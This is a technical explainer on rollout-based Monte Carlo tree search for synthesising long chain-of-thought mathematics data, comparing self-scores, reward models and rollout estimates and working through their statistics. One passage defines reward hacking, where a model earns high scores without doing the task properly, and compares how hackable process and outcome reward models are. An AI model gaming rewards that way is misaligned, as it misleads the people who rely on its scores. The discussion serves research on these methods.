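# Rollout-based tree search for generating long chain-of-thought training data

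## Background: long reasoning, tree search and sources of reward

Rollout-based tree search produces worked solutions for training language models. For each problem, a model proposes several possible next steps and completes the solution several times from each one. A program then compares the results with the known correct answer, and the search uses the share of correct results to choose which partial solutions to explore further. The method combines the step-by-step reasoning that language models write before answering with Monte Carlo tree search, an algorithm that came out of computer Go. It suits subjects such as mathematics, where a program can check the final answer.

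### Long chains of thought

A chain-of-thought is the intermediate reasoning that a model writes between the question and its final answer. For an ordinary school problem, this may be a few direct steps. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) use the term "long chain-of-thought" only for reasoning that has more tokens (words or pieces of words) than usual and in which the model also tries more than one approach, goes back to an earlier point when an approach fails, and finds and fixes its own mistakes. *Towards Reasoning Era* (2025), a survey of the field, similarly distinguishes long chains by their depth, exploration and reflection.

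Length alone is a poor sign of quality. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) counted words that signal rethinking and found fewer backtracks in correct chains than in incorrect ones, for every model and benchmark in the study. Part of the gap is presumably due to difficulty, since harder questions lead to both more backtracking and more errors. Still, anyone who collects long chains for training needs some way to check that they are correct.

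Models can learn to write long reasoning through supervised fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on questions paired with full solutions. Long solutions are hard to find because people seldom write down their false starts. Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025) met this problem in *MM-Verify* when training a model to check answers to mathematics questions with pictures, such as geometry diagrams and charts. The solutions in their source datasets were very short, and many gave only an answer, so they had a model write longer ones using a rollout-based tree search.

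Training on long chains of thought can greatly improve a model's accuracy. Yeo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on either long or short synthetic solutions to the same competition-style problems. On the MATH-500 benchmark, the model trained on long chains passed 70% accuracy and was still improving after 3.5 billion tokens of data. The model trained on short chains levelled off below 55%, gaining only about three points when its data increased from about 0.25 to 1.5 billion tokens. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding correct answers, then added more than three points to the long-chain model's accuracy and almost nothing to the short-chain model's. The two sets of solutions came from different teacher models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of length. It also relied on a teacher that already wrote long chains, and Yeo and colleagues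 describe how to obtain good ones as an open question.

### Direct sampling and rejection sampling

The simplest way to make synthetic solutions is direct sampling, in which the model writes *N* whole solutions to a question, each from scratch. Rejection sampling adds a program that compares each final answer with the known correct answer and discards the solutions that don't match.

In *FastMCTS*, a paper on more efficient tree search for data synthesis, Li, Lv and colleagues (2025) object that this procedure wastes effort on long or difficult problems and produces an unbalanced dataset. If each attempt is correct with probability *p*, then *N* independent attempts yield *pN* correct solutions on average, and at least one with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>. With 64 attempts, therefore, a question with *p* = 0.5 yields about 32 correct solutions, far more than needed, while a question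 with *p* = 0.01 more than half the time yields none.

The filter also ignores everything before the final answer. A lucky guess on a multiple-choice question passes, which is why Li and colleagues had a language model inspect the intermediate steps as well. The filter also discards a solution with nine good steps and a mistake in the tenth, without recording where the mistake occurred.

### A solution as a path in a tree

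A tree allows solutions to share their beginnings. The question is at the root, and every node below it stores one step, a unit of reasoning such as a sentence, an equation or a passage the model has labelled "Step 3". The children of a node are alternative next steps, so if the first nine steps are sound and the tenth is not, the search can keep the first nine and try a different tenth. A node's prefix is the question plus all steps up to and including the one at that node. A complete solution is a path from the root to a leaf that contains a final answer.

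The amount of text in each node is a design choice. In their survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe that small steps allow finer guidance but increase branching and computation. At the other extreme, some of the systems they cover store an entire answer in each node, and each edge represents a rewrite of the answer above it. A path through such a tree shows successive drafts rather than the step-by-step construction of a single solution.

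Even a small tree is too big to explore in full, so the search must be limited to some of the branches. Three alternatives at each of ten steps already make 3<sup>10</sup> = 59,049 complete solutions, and a language model could generate far more than three alternatives per step.

### The four phases and the UCT rule

Monte Carlo tree search, usually shortened to MCTS, makes that decision by repeating a loop. One pass of the loop is a search iteration, and it has four phases, which Winands, in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, an encyclopedia entry, sets out for games:

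1. **Selection.** The algorithm starts at the root and moves down the tree, choosing one child at each level, until it reaches a point where the tree can still grow.
2. **Expansion.** It adds one or more new nodes there. With a language model, this means sampling candidate next steps.
3. **Simulation.** It estimates how good a new node is. In the classic algorithm it does so by playing on from that position to the end of the game and noting the result.
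4. **Backpropagation.** It carries the result back up the path to the root, adding one to the visit count of every node on the way and updating each node's average result.

Tree search for mathematical reasoning with language models looks for one good sequence of steps, as Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning*. It can do this because there is no opponent, whereas a game tree must also represent the opponent's replies.

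Selection faces a dilemma. If the algorithm always follows the child with the best average so far, an unlucky early result can bury a good step for ever. If it spreads its visits evenly, it wastes most of them. The usual compromise is a rule called UCT (upper confidence bounds applied to trees), which Kocsis and Szepesvári, in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, introduced in 2006. At each level the algorithm picks the child *i* with the highest value of

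$$\mathrm{UCT}(i) = \frac{w_i}{n_i} + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln N_i}{n_i}}$$

Here *w<sub>i</sub>* is the total reward from all visits to child *i*, *n<sub>i</sub>* is the number of visits to that child, *N<sub>i</sub>* is the number of visits to its parent, ln is the natural logarithm, and *c* is a constant the user sets. The first term is the child's mean reward. The second is a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks as the child collects visits and grows slowly while the algorithm visits its siblings. An unvisited child would require division by zero, so programs give it a default value, often the maximum, to ensure the algorithm tries it early.

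Suppose a parent has 20 visits. Child A has received 15 of them with a mean reward of 0.6, and child B has received 5 with a mean of 0.4. With *c* = 0.4, Winands's example value, A scores about 0.78 and B about 0.71, so the algorithm selects A. With *c* = 1, A scores about 1.05 and B about 1.17, so it selects B.

The form of the bonus comes from the theory of multi-armed bandits, in which a gambler divides plays among slot machines with unknown payouts. For independent rewards between 0 and 1 and *c* = √2, the probability that a machine's observed mean is below its true mean by more than the bonus is at most *t*<sup>−4</sup> after *t* total plays. The rule therefore scores each option at roughly the highest value consistent with the data. In a tree, the rewards drift because better choices lower down change the results higher up. Kocsis and Szepesvári showed that, with a suitably larger bonus,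 the probability of choosing the wrong first action still falls to zero as the number of iterations grows.

That guarantee is of little use for the small number of rollouts in a typical language model search. The 2026 survey by Wei and colleagues lists 16 to 128 rollouts as typical for mathematics and logic, while Pachi, a strong Go program of the 2010s, ran 100,000 simulations for a single move. The theorem also assumes a fixed set of actions, but a language model's tree contains only the steps the model proposed.

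Having few simulations affects backpropagation too. Coulom's 2006 paper *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, which introduced the method, compared two ways of valuing a Go position from the moves below it. With 128 simulations, the average over all results had a typical error of 6.4 points of game score. The maximum, which is the value of the best-looking move, had an error of 41.7, because a move often looks best only through lucky results. The maximum became more accurate than the average only after many thousands of simulations. Most searches with language models use the average.

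### Where the reward comes from

The loop works with any number the simulation phase supplies. For language models, that number has come from a separately trained critic, the model's own judgement of its work, or rollouts that a program checks against an answer key.

Trained critics differ in their inputs and in what they predict. An outcome reward model takes a question and a complete solution and returns a single score, so it cannot by itself guide a search through unfinished solutions. A process reward model scores every step, ideally by whether that step is correct. A value model takes a partial solution and estimates the probability of reaching a correct final answer from there. Process rewards and values can differ, since a correct step may lead to a calculation that the model usually gets wrong. Researchers often blur the two, and *TDRM* (2025), a paper on training such critics, treats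 process rewards as values that a network learns.

Most of the expense of a process reward model is in its training data. An outcome model needs only questions with answers marked right or wrong, while a process model needs a label on each step. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) rates the annotation cost as low for outcome models and high for process models. The best-known collection of step labels is PRM800K, which accompanied the 2024 paper *Let's Verify Step by Step*. A trained reward model takes little compute to run. It typically needs one forward pass, a single run of the network over existing text, whereas generating text takes a pass for every new token. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) adds that process models may need several passes and are hard to train.

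Opinions differ on how well critics withstand reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores without doing the task properly. The *Hitchhiker's Guide* rates process models as harder to hack than outcome models, while the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that process rewards are easier to hack if badly specified. The two statements are compatible, but the warning matters more for search, because a search favors whatever scores highest, including prefixes that the critic overrates.

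To get a self-score, the search prompts the model that wrote a step or answer to rate it, for instance from 0 to 100. This requires no separate critic model, labels or answer key, and the model generates only a short piece of text per rating. Self-scores can be unreliable, however, because a model that makes a mistake may well fail to detect it.

Rollouts score a prefix by completing it several times instead of having a model judge it. Each rollout is one continuation, sampled from the prefix through to a final answer, and the prefix's reward is the share of its rollouts that match the known answer. The completer, the model that writes the rollouts, is usually the same model that proposes the steps, so no separate model has to be trained. However, scoring four candidate steps with eight 500-token rollouts per step takes 16,000 tokens, where a process reward model might need four forward passes.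 The method also requires knowing the answer in advance, so it can't be used on a user's new question, but it can be used to make training data from problems with known answers.

### What "MCTS" refers to

Papers on language models use the name MCTS for searches with quite different rewards, and MM-Verify reflects the resulting confusion. Sun and colleagues explain that they did not apply "the traditional MCTS tree search" directly because multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, often fail to produce reliable rewards. Historically, MCTS did not get its rewards by asking a model for them, although this wording suggests that it did.

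Coulom turned to random play because nobody could write a good evaluator for Go positions. His program, Crazy Stone, valued a position by averaging the outcomes of many random continuations, and it won a tournament on the small 9×9 board. Winands defines MCTS as a search that does not require an evaluation function, but it could use one from early on. Kocsis and Szepesvári allowed for stopping a simulation early and evaluating the position reached, and some later Go programs learned simple linear value functions.

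*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) described AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that introduced deep value networks. The team trained a network to predict the winner from 30 million positions, taken from separate games of self-play. A single evaluation by this network was nearly as accurate as rollouts by AlphaGo's strongest move-picking network and took 15,000 times less computation. AlphaGo still used rollouts, played by a faster and weaker policy. An equal mix of rollout results and value-network predictions won at least 95% of games against versions that used other combinations of components. A year later, its successor, described in *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017), dropped rollouts and evaluated positions with its neural network alone.

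Sun and colleagues tried and rejected a "naive MCTS" that belongs to neither tradition. They describe it as refining answers through repeated self-reflection, and cite MCTSr (Monte Carlo tree self-refine). In MCTSr, the nodes are whole answers, the edges are rewrites, and the rewards are the model's scores of its own answers. The search that Sun and colleagues built instead uses the share of correct rollouts as the reward and is much closer to Coulom's original.

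Language model rollouts resemble those in Go but are much slower. AlphaGo's fast policy chose a move in two microseconds, so a program could play out thousands of games and average out their errors. A language model must generate the rest of the solution token by token. Each language model rollout may be more informative, though. Li and colleagues argue that one random game reveals little about a Go position, whereas the final answer of a written solution correlates strongly with the soundness of the reasoning that led to it.

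## Why a model's scores of its own steps mislead a search

Self-scores take little compute and need no answer key, and several well-known searches rely on them, with mixed results. A scorer that is right most of the time can still mislead a search, because the search uses it to score many wrong candidates and then builds on whichever candidates score highest.

### How a search obtains self-scores

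*Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (Hao, Gu and colleagues, 2023) described RAP (reasoning via planning), an early tree search over a language model's reasoning steps. After the model proposes a step, RAP can ask it "Is this reasoning step correct?" and use the probability it assigns to "Yes" as the next word as the step's reward. The rationale is that recognizing an error is sometimes easier than avoiding it.

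RAP can also use other rewards, such as the probability the model gave to the step when proposing it, the agreement among repeated answers to the same sub-question, or a hand-written rule for the task. Its average success rate of 64% on Blocksworld, a puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks, is not evidence for the "Yes" question, because the rewards there were the step's probability and a count of the goal conditions met.

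MCTSr, the method that MM-Verify tried and rejected, asks for a number instead. In *Accessing GPT-4 level Mathematical Olympiad Solutions via Monte Carlo Tree Self-refine*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) have the model criticize a whole answer, rewrite it in light of the criticism, and rate the new version from −100 to 100. Without further constraints, the ratings were too similar to separate good answers from bad. The prompt therefore demands the strictest standards, the program lowers any rating above 95 by a constant, and the model rates each answer repeatedly. The value of an answer *a* with ratings *R<sub>a</sub>* is

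$$Q(a) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\min R_a + \operatorname{mean} R_a\right)$$

Ratings of 80, 70 and 30 have a mean of 60 and a minimum of 30, and the value is the average of those two, 45. Backpropagation then averages this value with the value of the best rewrite below it. With Llama-3-8B and eight search iterations, accuracy on 5,000 competition problems from the MATH dataset rose from 24.4% to 58.2%. However, the baselines were a single answer and a single rewrite, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the ratings and how much from the extra attempts.

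Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *MASTER*, went further and removed the simulation phase. The model checks the facts in its work, then gives a score *r*<sub>0</sub> and its confidence *c*<sub>0</sub> in that score. If *r̄* is the average reward from later attempts below the node, the node's value is

$$Q = c_0 r_0 + (1 - c_0)\,\bar r$$

If the model gives a flawed step a score of 0.9 with a confidence of 0.9, the step's value falls only to 0.81 even when every later attempt from it earns 0. This makes a confident mistake very hard to correct. Gan and colleagues dropped simulation partly because checking a simulated answer requires knowing the true one, but this is not an obstacle when the problems come with an answer key.

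### How selection magnifies scoring errors

Suppose a model proposes ten next steps for a hard problem and only one is sound. A judge accepts 90% of sound steps and 30% of unsound ones. On average, it accepts 0.9 sound steps and 2.7 unsound ones, so three-quarters of the steps it accepts are unsound. This happens even though the judge classifies 72% of the candidates correctly, because unsound candidates outnumber sound ones nine to one.

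If five of the ten candidates were sound, the same judge would accept an average of 4.5 sound steps and 1.5 unsound ones, so three-quarters of the accepted steps would be sound. A judge can therefore work well on easy problems and fail on hard ones, where search could help most.

In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) measured such rates for three models. They took 450 solutions from PRM800K in which human annotators had approved every step, and had a language model replace one middle step in each with a plausible but illogical version. Given the preceding steps, each model judged separately whether the original step and the altered step followed from them. The last column below applies the measured rates to the example of ten candidates, one of which is a sound step.

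| Judge | Broken steps flagged | Sound steps wrongly flagged | Sound share of the accepted pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 60% |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 55% |

Even the best of these pools is 40% unsound. The judges also searched for planted errors in other models' work, which may well be easier than finding subtle errors in their own. When they examined entire solutions, they wrongly flagged 40% to 55% of the flawless ones and identified the exact broken step in only 56% to 68% of the altered ones.

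A tree search makes such a choice at every level. If the chosen step is sound with probability 0.6, independently at each of five levels, the whole path is sound only about 8% of the time. UCT can move visits away from a bad branch, but only if later rewards reveal the problem, and with self-scores those rewards come from the same model. Rating a step repeatedly averages out random variation, but a model that misses a lost minus sign once may miss it every time. Checking a rollout's final answer against an answer key is more likely to expose the mistake, because the wrong sign will usually make that answer wrong.

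*When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?* (Chen, White and colleagues, 2024) tested how accurate a judge must be for tree search to outperform other methods. The researchers built an artificial judge that had access to the correct results and inverted its score at a chosen rate. They used it with three methods on school mathematics and database queries: picking the best of several complete programs, repeatedly correcting a program, and tree search. When the judge was at most 80% accurate, tree search did consistently worse than the other two methods. It did better only at about 90% accuracy, and it took at least 10 to 20 times as long.

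The real judges mostly fell short of that. CodeLlama-13B, which also wrote the programs, scored the correct program higher in 62.2% of right–wrong pairs in mathematics, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-4-Turbo reached 93.8% in mathematics but only about 76% on the two sets of database queries. These models are now old, and stronger ones would presumably do better.

The 90% threshold may not apply to every search. Chen and colleagues gave each step the maximum score among its simulated completions, and taking the maximum tends to select scores that are too high by chance, as Coulom found in Go. A search that averages the scores might work with a less accurate judge. However, Chen and colleagues' judges rated finished programs. Scoring steps requires the harder task of rating partial programs, which the models had struggled with in preliminary trials.

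### The failed search in MM-Verify

Sun and colleagues tested a self-scored search in the style of MCTSr on MathVista, a benchmark of mathematical questions about pictures. They compared it with majority voting, which takes the model's most common answer over several attempts. The table also includes the accuracy they list for each model answering once.

| Model | One answer | Self-scored search | Majority voting |
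|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 46.5% | 35.8% | 45.2% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 52.5% | 50.4% | 57.1% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 51.1% | 54.9% | 51.1% |

For the first two models, the search did worse than voting over four samples or even answering once. The paper attributes this to hallucination, the tendency to state plausible falsehoods, which it considers much more common in multimodal models than in text-only ones.

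LLaVA-OneVision is a counterexample to this interpretation, since it is also multimodal and the search improved its accuracy. It is less clear whether the search beat voting. The model's voting results are identical to its single-answer results overall and in all five question categories, which would be very unlikely with a real vote.

Sun and colleagues also did not measure hallucination, and the results by category fit the explanation poorly. If misread pictures were the main cause, the search should do badly on geometry, which depends heavily on the diagram. Yet on geometry it beat the reported voting figure for all three models, by 4.8 to 8.7 points. It fell furthest below voting on word problems, where Llama scored 16.1% with the search and 48.9% with voting.

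The experiment also supports this decision only indirectly. Its nodes were whole answers, so it tested rating and rewriting answers rather than scoring steps. It also measured how often the system answered correctly. Someone making training data can discard wrong solutions using the answer key, and would want to know how many correct and useful solutions each search finds for the compute it uses.

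A different experiment in the same paper gives better evidence against self-judgement. Qwen2-VL-7B judged each of its own sampled answers, and the program took a vote among those it approved. With 4 samples, this scored 57.9%, against 57.1% for ordinary voting. With 12 samples, it scored 54.4%, against 62.9%. If the model had discarded answers at random, accuracy should still have tended to rise with more samples. The decline suggests that the model systematically favored some wrong answers. Using the ten-times-larger Qwen2-VL-72B as the judge raised the 12-sample score only to 55.7%.

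### A multimodal search in which self-scores helped

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *VReST*, obtained a very different result with the same Qwen2-VL-7B on the same benchmark. Each node in their tree is a reasoning step, made up of a sub-question and its answer. The model gives two "Yes" probabilities for it, one for whether the sub-questions so far are useful and one for whether the latest answer is correct. The reward is their geometric mean,

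$$R = \sqrt{P_{\text{useful}} \times P_{\text{correct}}}$$

so probabilities of 0.6 and 0.8 give a reward of about 0.69.

After ten search iterations, the path with the highest average reward gave the right answer 64.5% of the time, and a vote among the best paths reached 65.4%, compared with 62.3% for voting over ordinary chains of thought. Replacing the initial scores of all intermediate steps with a constant 0.5 lowered the accuracy of the vote among the best paths to 59.5%. The step scores evidently carried useful information, so multimodal models have at least some ability to score their own reasoning. MM-Verify's poor result is probably due in large part to the MCTSr design.

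However, the margin over voting is small for the extra work. One VReST iteration can generate up to 40 steps, with five candidates at each of up to eight levels, and the model judges each one twice. The comparison matches the number of search iterations to the number of sampled chains, not the computation used, so voting with the same token budget might close the gap. The result also depended on how the search used its scores. Following the highest-valued step at each level gave 60.0%, less than voting, whereas averaging rewards along complete paths gave 64.5%. Zhang, Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the model's biases can spread through its rewards and that they tested only one model.

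The case for self-scores in text-only mathematics is somewhat older. Hao and colleagues reported that RAP beat chain-of-thought prompting on school problems, with and without voting. Sun and colleagues accept that self-criticism can help text-only models, and their earlier system, BEATS, used a form of it called back-verification.

### How well newer models judge steps

The move to reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before answering, greatly improved error detection. *ProcessBench* (2024) tests whether a judge can find the first wrong step in a mathematical solution or recognise that the solution is sound. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed and on sound solutions (*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, 2026), so a judge that approves everything scores zero. Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, a large mathematics model from before this move,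 scored 45.5, while the early reasoning model o1-mini scored 87.9. The best open model tested, QwQ-32B-Preview, rivalled GPT-4o but fell short of o1-mini, according to the review *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025).

*Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) found that reasoning models located errors much better than non-reasoning models of similar or larger size. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a small model with 14 billion parameters, found the error in 56.5% to 92.0% of cases, depending on the task.

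Better judges can still be biased. *LUCID* (Murugaboopathy, Daoud and Jerzak, 2026) had GPT-5-mini rate 594,690 steps from PRM800K and compared its ratings with the human labels. On the evaluation set, 91.6% of the steps were sound, but the model agreed with the labels only 79.0% of the time, so approving every step would have been more accurate. With equal numbers of sound and unsound steps, its accuracy was 57.1%. That figure probably understates its ability to spot real mistakes, because the comparison groups steps labeled neutral with the unsound ones.

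The model was mainly too strict, and it became stricter as a solution went on. The share of steps it accepted was 2.7 points too high in the first fifth of a solution and 32.2 points too low in the last fifth. For steps longer than 200 characters, the share was about 30 points too low. Telling the model about its bias raised its overall accuracy to 85.7%, but its accuracy on the balanced set rose only to 58.3%. The feedback made it more lenient but not much better at distinguishing sound steps from unsound ones. GLM-5.2, a model from another developer, started at 84.4% accuracy and also tended to underrate calculations and checks.

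Biases like these would affect some parts of a search more than others. UCT compares siblings, which are at the same depth, so extra strictness toward late steps should lower their scores by similar amounts and largely cancel out. But siblings can differ in length, so a bias against long steps would favor shorter ones. If a rule picks the path with the best average score, strictness toward late steps would tend to favor solutions with fewer steps. GPT-5-mini's acceptance rate for steps that check earlier work was also 11.9 points too low, and such checks are part of what long chain-of-thought data is meant to teach.

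These measurements all concern text. A judge of multimodal reasoning must also detect when a solution misreads the picture. *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026) describes a test that adds visual or logical errors to solutions while keeping the final answers correct.

Most of these studies also had models judge work that wasn't their own. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, had eight open models with 3 to 120 billion parameters check their own reasoning. Over repeated rounds of checking and correction, the models flagged 75.7% of wrong answers and accepted 74.9% of right ones. At those rates, if one answer in ten were right, only about a quarter of the accepted answers would be right, much as in the earlier example. The procedure explains some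 of this, because right answers that a model wrongly flags go through further checks.

MM-Verify's objection to self-scores is therefore still reasonable for small open models and for vision-language models like the ones it tested. It is much less convincing for strong reasoning models on text, although their scores still need checking for bias. Samanta and colleagues found that larger models were not consistently better at judging whether their answers were right, so size alone does not guarantee reliable scores.

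Larger models were better at finding the first mistake once they knew an answer was wrong. When the eight models wrote their reasoning as separate steps, they cut the solution off before the first error in 36% to 90% of cases, judged against a consensus of three Claude models. Continuing from an error-free prefix was 2.7 times as likely to produce a correct answer as continuing from a flawed one. The models' main difficulty was deciding whether the answer was wrong, which can be checked against the answer key for problems with known answers.

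## Estimating a step's value by finishing the solution from it

A search cannot check an unfinished solution against an answer key, so it checks rollouts from that solution instead.

### Soft and hard estimates

To score a step, the search samples *l* rollouts from its prefix. A program extracts the final answers *a*<sub>1</sub>, …, *a<sub>l</sub>*, compares each with the correct answer *a*\*, and divides the number of matches by *l*. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *MATH-SHEPHERD*, call this the soft estimate. Their hard estimate is 1 if at least one rollout is correct and 0 otherwise:

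$$\hat p_{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{l}\sum_{j=1}^{l} \mathbb{1}[a_j = a^*] \qquad\qquad \hat p_{\text{hard}} = \max_{j}\, \mathbb{1}[a_j = a^*]$$

The symbol 𝟙[·] equals 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 when it is false.

Suppose three pens cost $2 and the question asks for the price of twelve. One candidate first step is "Twelve pens make four groups of three." Six of eight rollouts from it end in the correct answer, $8, so its soft estimate is 0.75. Another candidate, "Each pen costs $1.50," inverts the ratio. Seven of its eight rollouts end in a wrong price, such as $18, but in one the completer corrects the error and gets $8, so its soft estimate is 0.125. The hard estimate is 1 for both steps, so the search cannot use it to choose between them.

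Some systems set a threshold between these two. *Learning to Reason via Self-Iterative Process Feedback for Small Language Models* (Chen, Wang and Zhang, 2024) samples eight rollouts and counts a step as correct if more than a chosen number succeed. With the threshold at zero, this is the hard estimate. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (Sun, Du and colleagues, 2025) divides the estimate for a prefix by the estimate for the bare question and accepts the step if the ratio is above 0.5. This corrects for difficulty, since a success rate of 0.2 is poor on a question the completer usually solves but very good on one it solves 5% of the time. The correction matters less in tree search, because UCT compares sibling steps on the same question. MM-Verify uses the plain soft estimate.

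The model writes the continuations, and a program checks their final answers against an answer key. The key has no information about individual steps, so a step is judged only by whether the model can reach the correct answer from it. Errors in the key distort the estimate, as do errors in matching answers, such as treating 0.5 and 1/2 as different.

### What the soft estimate measures

Each rollout succeeds with probability *p*, the step value. The soft estimate is the fraction of *l* rollouts that succeed. Its expected value is *p* for any *l*, so it is unbiased, though a single estimate may be too high or too low.

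It is unbiased only for the success rate of this particular completer. *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026), a paper on calibrating models' confidence, makes this point about the same estimator, and *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) includes the completer in its notation for both estimates. The value of *p* also changes with the prompt and with the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are. If the program cuts off rollouts at a token limit and counts them as wrong, a lower limit reduces the value of every step that needs a long continuation. None of these numbers is the probability that the step is logically correct.

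A step's estimated value depends on which model completes the solution. Chen, Wang and Zhang used DeepSeekMath-7B-Instruct to complete mathematical steps written by models with one or two billion parameters, so their estimates describe what the larger model could do with a step. That is reasonable for labelling steps as right or wrong, but it might steer a search that has to continue with the small model toward steps that model can't finish. When the same model proposes and completes steps with the same settings, the estimate directly measures the search's own chance of success from that point.

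The hard estimate has a different expected value, 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*l*</sup>, which grows with the number of rollouts. A step with a value of 0.05 gets a hard estimate of 1 about 19% of the time with four rollouts, 34% with eight and 56% with sixteen. Hard estimates are therefore comparable only if they use the same *l*.

Sun, Du and colleagues argue that a simple count depends too much on chance when there are few rollouts. They instead use a sum that weights each rollout by the logarithm of its perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the text was under the model. This seems to be a mistake, because sampling already produces likely continuations more often, so an equally weighted average needs no adjustment. Their formula as printed also gives more weight to the less likely rollouts. If one correct rollout has a log-perplexity of 0.1 and one incorrect rollout has 0.3, the formula gives 0.25,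 although half the rollouts were correct.

### How far off a few rollouts can be

The variance of the soft estimate is *p*(1 − *p*)/*l*, so its standard error, the typical size of its error, is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{l}}$$

The error is largest at *p* = 0.5, where it is 0.25 with four rollouts, 0.18 with eight and 0.125 with sixteen. Halving the error takes four times as many rollouts at any *p*. The error shrinks to zero as *p* approaches 0 or 1, because nearly all the rollouts then end the same way.

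This formula requires knowing *p*. Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound that holds for any *p*, and Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, applies it to rollouts. With probability at least 1 − *δ*,

$$|\hat p_{\text{soft}} - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2l}}$$

With eight rollouts and 95% confidence, the bound on the estimate's error is 0.48, which is almost no guarantee. Reducing it to 0.1 takes 185 rollouts per step.

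Another approach, used in *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026), is to describe the plausible values of a step with a Beta distribution, a standard way to represent uncertainty about a probability. If every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand, then after *k* successes in *l* rollouts the value follows a Beta(1 + *k*, 1 + *l* − *k*) distribution. Four successes in eight rollouts give a 95% range of about 0.21 to 0.79. With no successes in eight, there is still a 39% chance that the value is above 0.1. A score of zero is therefore weak evidence that a step can't lead to a correct answer, even though the standard error formula gives an uncertainty of zero.

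A search mostly requires ranking sibling steps correctly, which is easier than estimating their exact values. The table shows how often independent rollouts rank a step with a value of 0.6 above a sibling with a value of 0.4.

| Rollouts per step | Right order | Tie | Wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 59% | 23% | 17% |
| 8 | 72% | 14% | 14% |
| 16 | 84% | 7% | 9% |
| 32 | 93% | 3% | 4% |

With four rollouts per step, the search ranks the two steps wrongly about one time in six. If it breaks ties at random, it chooses the worse step 29% of the time. Doubling to eight rollouts per step mainly turns ties into correct rankings and reduces wrong rankings by only a fifth.

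Noise also inflates the highest score among siblings, as Coulom found in Go. If four siblings all have a value of 0.5 and each gets four rollouts, the highest of the four estimates averages about 0.75, although each estimate is unbiased on its own. The uncertainty bonus in UCT helps correct this.

On very hard questions, every rollout may fail, which leaves the search no basis for choosing between steps. If four siblings each have a value of 0.02 and each gets eight rollouts, all four score zero about half the time. Sun, Du and colleagues therefore give harder questions more rollouts. They start with 16 from the bare question and add more until over ten have succeeded.

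Many steps have similar values. In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) estimated step values on problems from the MATH dataset and found that most steps hardly changed the probability of a correct answer. Close values take more rollouts to tell apart, about four times as many for 0.55 and 0.45 as for 0.6 and 0.4. But ranking them wrongly also does less harm, because taking the worse step lowers the search's chance of success by only 0.1 instead of 0.2.

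Emadi gives a theoretical reason to expect small differences in value between good and bad steps early in a long solution. If each later step weakens the signal separating a good start from a bad one by a constant factor, the number of rollouts needed to detect a bad step grows exponentially with its distance from the answer. For example, when the remaining signal is multiplied by 0.9 at each step, a step ten places earlier needs nearly three times as many rollouts. The model fits mistakes that the completer can later repair, but it fits less well when a solution depends on one early insight, because the difference in value can then persist to the end.

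Separately sampled rollouts from a fixed prefix succeed or fail independently, even though an error in the prefix lowers *p* for all of them. Emadi also argues that rollouts from the same prefix are correlated because they inherit the same errors, and that this severely limits the benefit of adding more. With a correlation of 0.2, even 500 rollouts would be worth only five independent ones. That limit does not apply to the estimator here, which measures the value of one fixed prefix. It applies when estimating the model's typical performance from many rollouts of a few prefixes. Rollouts from a fixed prefix could still be correlated if they shared random numbers, or if the completer saw earlier attempts before writing the next.

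### Agreement with human labels

Wang and colleagues labeled 160 steps from GSM8K, a set of school word problems, by hand and compared their labels with rollout estimates. With four rollouts per step from LLaMA2-70B, the hard estimate matched the human label 86% of the time. The small sample leaves an uncertainty of about five points in either direction. The figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how many of the steps were sound, since a rule that approved every step would also score well if most were.

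Agreement fell with more than four rollouts, which the paper attributes to false positives. Under the hard estimate, if the completer recovers from an unsound step 5% of the time, that step is about three times as likely to get a positive label with sixteen rollouts as with four. More rollouts help when a step is sound but the solution is hard to finish from it. A sound step with a value of 0.2 gets no successful rollouts 41% of the time with four rollouts, but only 3% of the time with sixteen. A moderate number balances the two kinds of error, and the best number depends on the completer and the problems.

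Soft estimates moved steadily closer to the human labels with more rollouts. This is expected, because extra rollouts only reduce the noise around the same *p*. Wang and colleagues still trained their process reward model on hard estimates, mainly because binary labels fit easily into ordinary language model training. They found no substantial difference between models trained on hard and soft estimates. That result does not carry over to search, which uses each estimate directly and cannot average out errors over hundreds of thousands of examples.

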